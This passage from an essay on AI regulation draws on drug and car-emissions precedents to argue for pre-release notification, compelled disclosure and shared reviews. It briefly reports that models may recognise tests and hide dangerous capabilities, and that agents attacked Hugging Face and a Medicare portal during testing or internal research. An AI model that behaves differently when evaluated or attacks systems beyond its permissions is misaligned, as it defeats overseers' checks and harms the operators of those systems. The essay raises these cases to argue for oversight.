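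Bengio and colleagues warn that models may recognise tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The nearest precedent is from the car industry, where American regulators revealed in 2015 that Volkswagen had installed software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. University researchers had helped to expose it by measuring emissions on the road, and the EU later added road tests to its rules. The equivalent for AI would be to check records of what models do in real use. Regulators would also need access to models' activations, which the EU's rules allow. Neither method is sure to work, and while some engineers at Volkswagen knew about the software, AI developers may not know that their models recognise tests.

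Small markets face a different risk, that a company will leave rather than comply. Drug companies often don't apply for approval in small countries because the sales wouldn't justify the work. AI companies have withheld products even from large markets. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Reliance is the best answer because a country that accepts an existing review requires little extra work from the company. A government that creates its own forms and tests is more likely to go without the product.

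Much of the danger from frontier models arises before sale, inside the developer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were running in tests or internal research, so a regulator that examined only products on the market would have seen them too late. Medicines law offers a useful precedent, because the FDA gets involved before the first human volunteer takes a drug. The equivalent for AI would be requiring developers to notify a regulator before giving a powerful new model access to the internet or to their own systems. California's confidential summaries of internal risk are a modest start, but the EU's research exemption is a serious gap.

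This duty would have to come mainly from the countries where developers are based. The European Union could require evidence about internal testing as a condition of selling in Europe, as the FDA does with foreign factories, but a developer might keep its most capable model for its own use and sell a weaker one. Buyers abroad would then have no leverage over the model that worried them most. Only the developer's home country can inspect it without first offering something in return.

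Compelled disclosure is the part of drug regulation that AI regulators could adopt most easily. It doesn't require agreement on what makes a model safe, and the EU has already written most of the necessary rules. Requiring approval before every release is harder to justify while the tests are so uncertain, except for models that a developer's own evidence suggests could help someone cause mass casualties or attack essential services.

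Governments cannot rely on someone else's review of an AI model until a good enough one exists. The EU or the British institute could provide one by examining a model in depth and, with the developer's consent, sharing the confidential report with other governments, as the WHO does for drugs with the manufacturer's consent. Kenya already belongs to the network and could be among the first to receive the report. Its officials could then focus on how the model works in Swahili, mobile money and local clinics, which the original reviewers would probably have missed.
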